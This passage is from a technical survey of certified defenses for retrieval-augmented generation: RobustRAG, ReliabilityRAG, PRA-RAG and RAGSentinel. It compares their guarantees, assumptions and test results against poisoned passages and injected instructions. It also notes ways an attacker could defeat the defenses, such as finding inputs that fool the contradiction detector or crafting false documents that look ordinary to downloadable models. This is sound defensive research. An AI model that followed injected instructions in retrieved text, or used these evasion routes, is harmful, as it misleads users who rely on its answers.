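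RobustRAG had little effect on ordinary accuracy. On one set of questions about recent events, the Mistral model answered 69% correctly with standard RAG and 71% with the keyword version of RobustRAG. An injected instruction in one passage cut accuracy to 5% with standard RAG, compared with 72% with RobustRAG. RobustRAG's certified accuracy on the same questions was 38%, so its true accuracy under the worst possible passage is between 38% and 72%. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as standard RAG, a much smaller slowdown than image smoothing causes.

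Among the defenses for generated text, this defense has the guarantee closest to the image certificates. The proof holds for any content in the malicious passage, fluent or not, even if the attacker knows the whole system. It does not depend on how the model reacts to that content.

Like PatchCleanser, it certifies only test cases, because the certification program needs the clean passages and the correct answer. The operator of a live system can't count the malicious passages in a search result, and certified accuracy falls to zero when they make up half of it. The model also processes one passage at a time, which doesn't suit questions that require combining several. An answer to an open question counts as correct if it contains the expected words anywhere, so "Mount Fuji, not Mount Everest" would pass when the correct answer is Mount Everest.

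### Do the newer retrieval defenses prove as much?

Three successors to RobustRAG report good results in tests, but their guarantees either assume more or cover less. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object in *ReliabilityRAG* that RobustRAG loses information by reducing answers to keywords or token probabilities, which hurts ordinary performance and long answers. Like RobustRAG, their system gets a separate answer from each document, but it then uses another model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and the language model reads them together.

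If the contradiction detector never made a mistake, this would remove every malicious document as long as they were fewer than half. With an imperfect detector, the theorem requires that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and that the probability of a false contradiction between two honest documents is less than 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest documents. That limit is about 6% for eight honest documents and 0.6% for 80. The theorem guarantees a high chance of success only when there are many documents, but the detector has to become more accurate as their number grows.

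The theorem also assumes a limit on how often the detector misses a contradiction between an honest answer and a malicious one. Shen and colleagues cite 70.2% accuracy for their detector on a standard set of deliberately difficult examples, but an attacker can look for harder ones. The guarantee therefore depends on a trained model performing well on text an attacker has influenced, much as purification depended on a denoiser.

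*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not certify the answer itself. It turns small groups of passages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and looks for a tight cluster containing more than half of the groups, so most groups must be clean. Ten passages form 45 possible pairs. Two malicious passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only 21.

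The theorem limits how far an attacker can move the centre of the cluster. With the approximation that Tan and colleagues use, the limit is three times the cluster's estimated radius, which they measure as an angle. No two directions can differ by more than 180 degrees, so the limit rules nothing out once the radius reaches 60 degrees. Even a small shift doesn't guarantee the same answer, because the theorem doesn't cover how the language model responds to it. DiffPure's distance bound left the same gap for images. In one test with 20% of the passages poisoned, the system kept 71% accuracy and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. The defense mainly targets false information, not injected instructions.

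In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare how each document changes the internal values of a separate language model, then discard the documents whose effects differ most from the majority. They prove that this leaves only clean documents if fewer than half are malicious and the malicious documents' effects are far enough from those of the clean ones. The defender doesn't know which documents are malicious, so they can't confirm this separation for a live question.

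The tests include attackers who know the whole procedure but can't query the separate model or compute its gradients. Keeping that model secret is doubtful protection, because the defender can use any freely available model and an attacker can download the same ones. The attacker could then try to write false documents that look ordinary to all the likely candidates.
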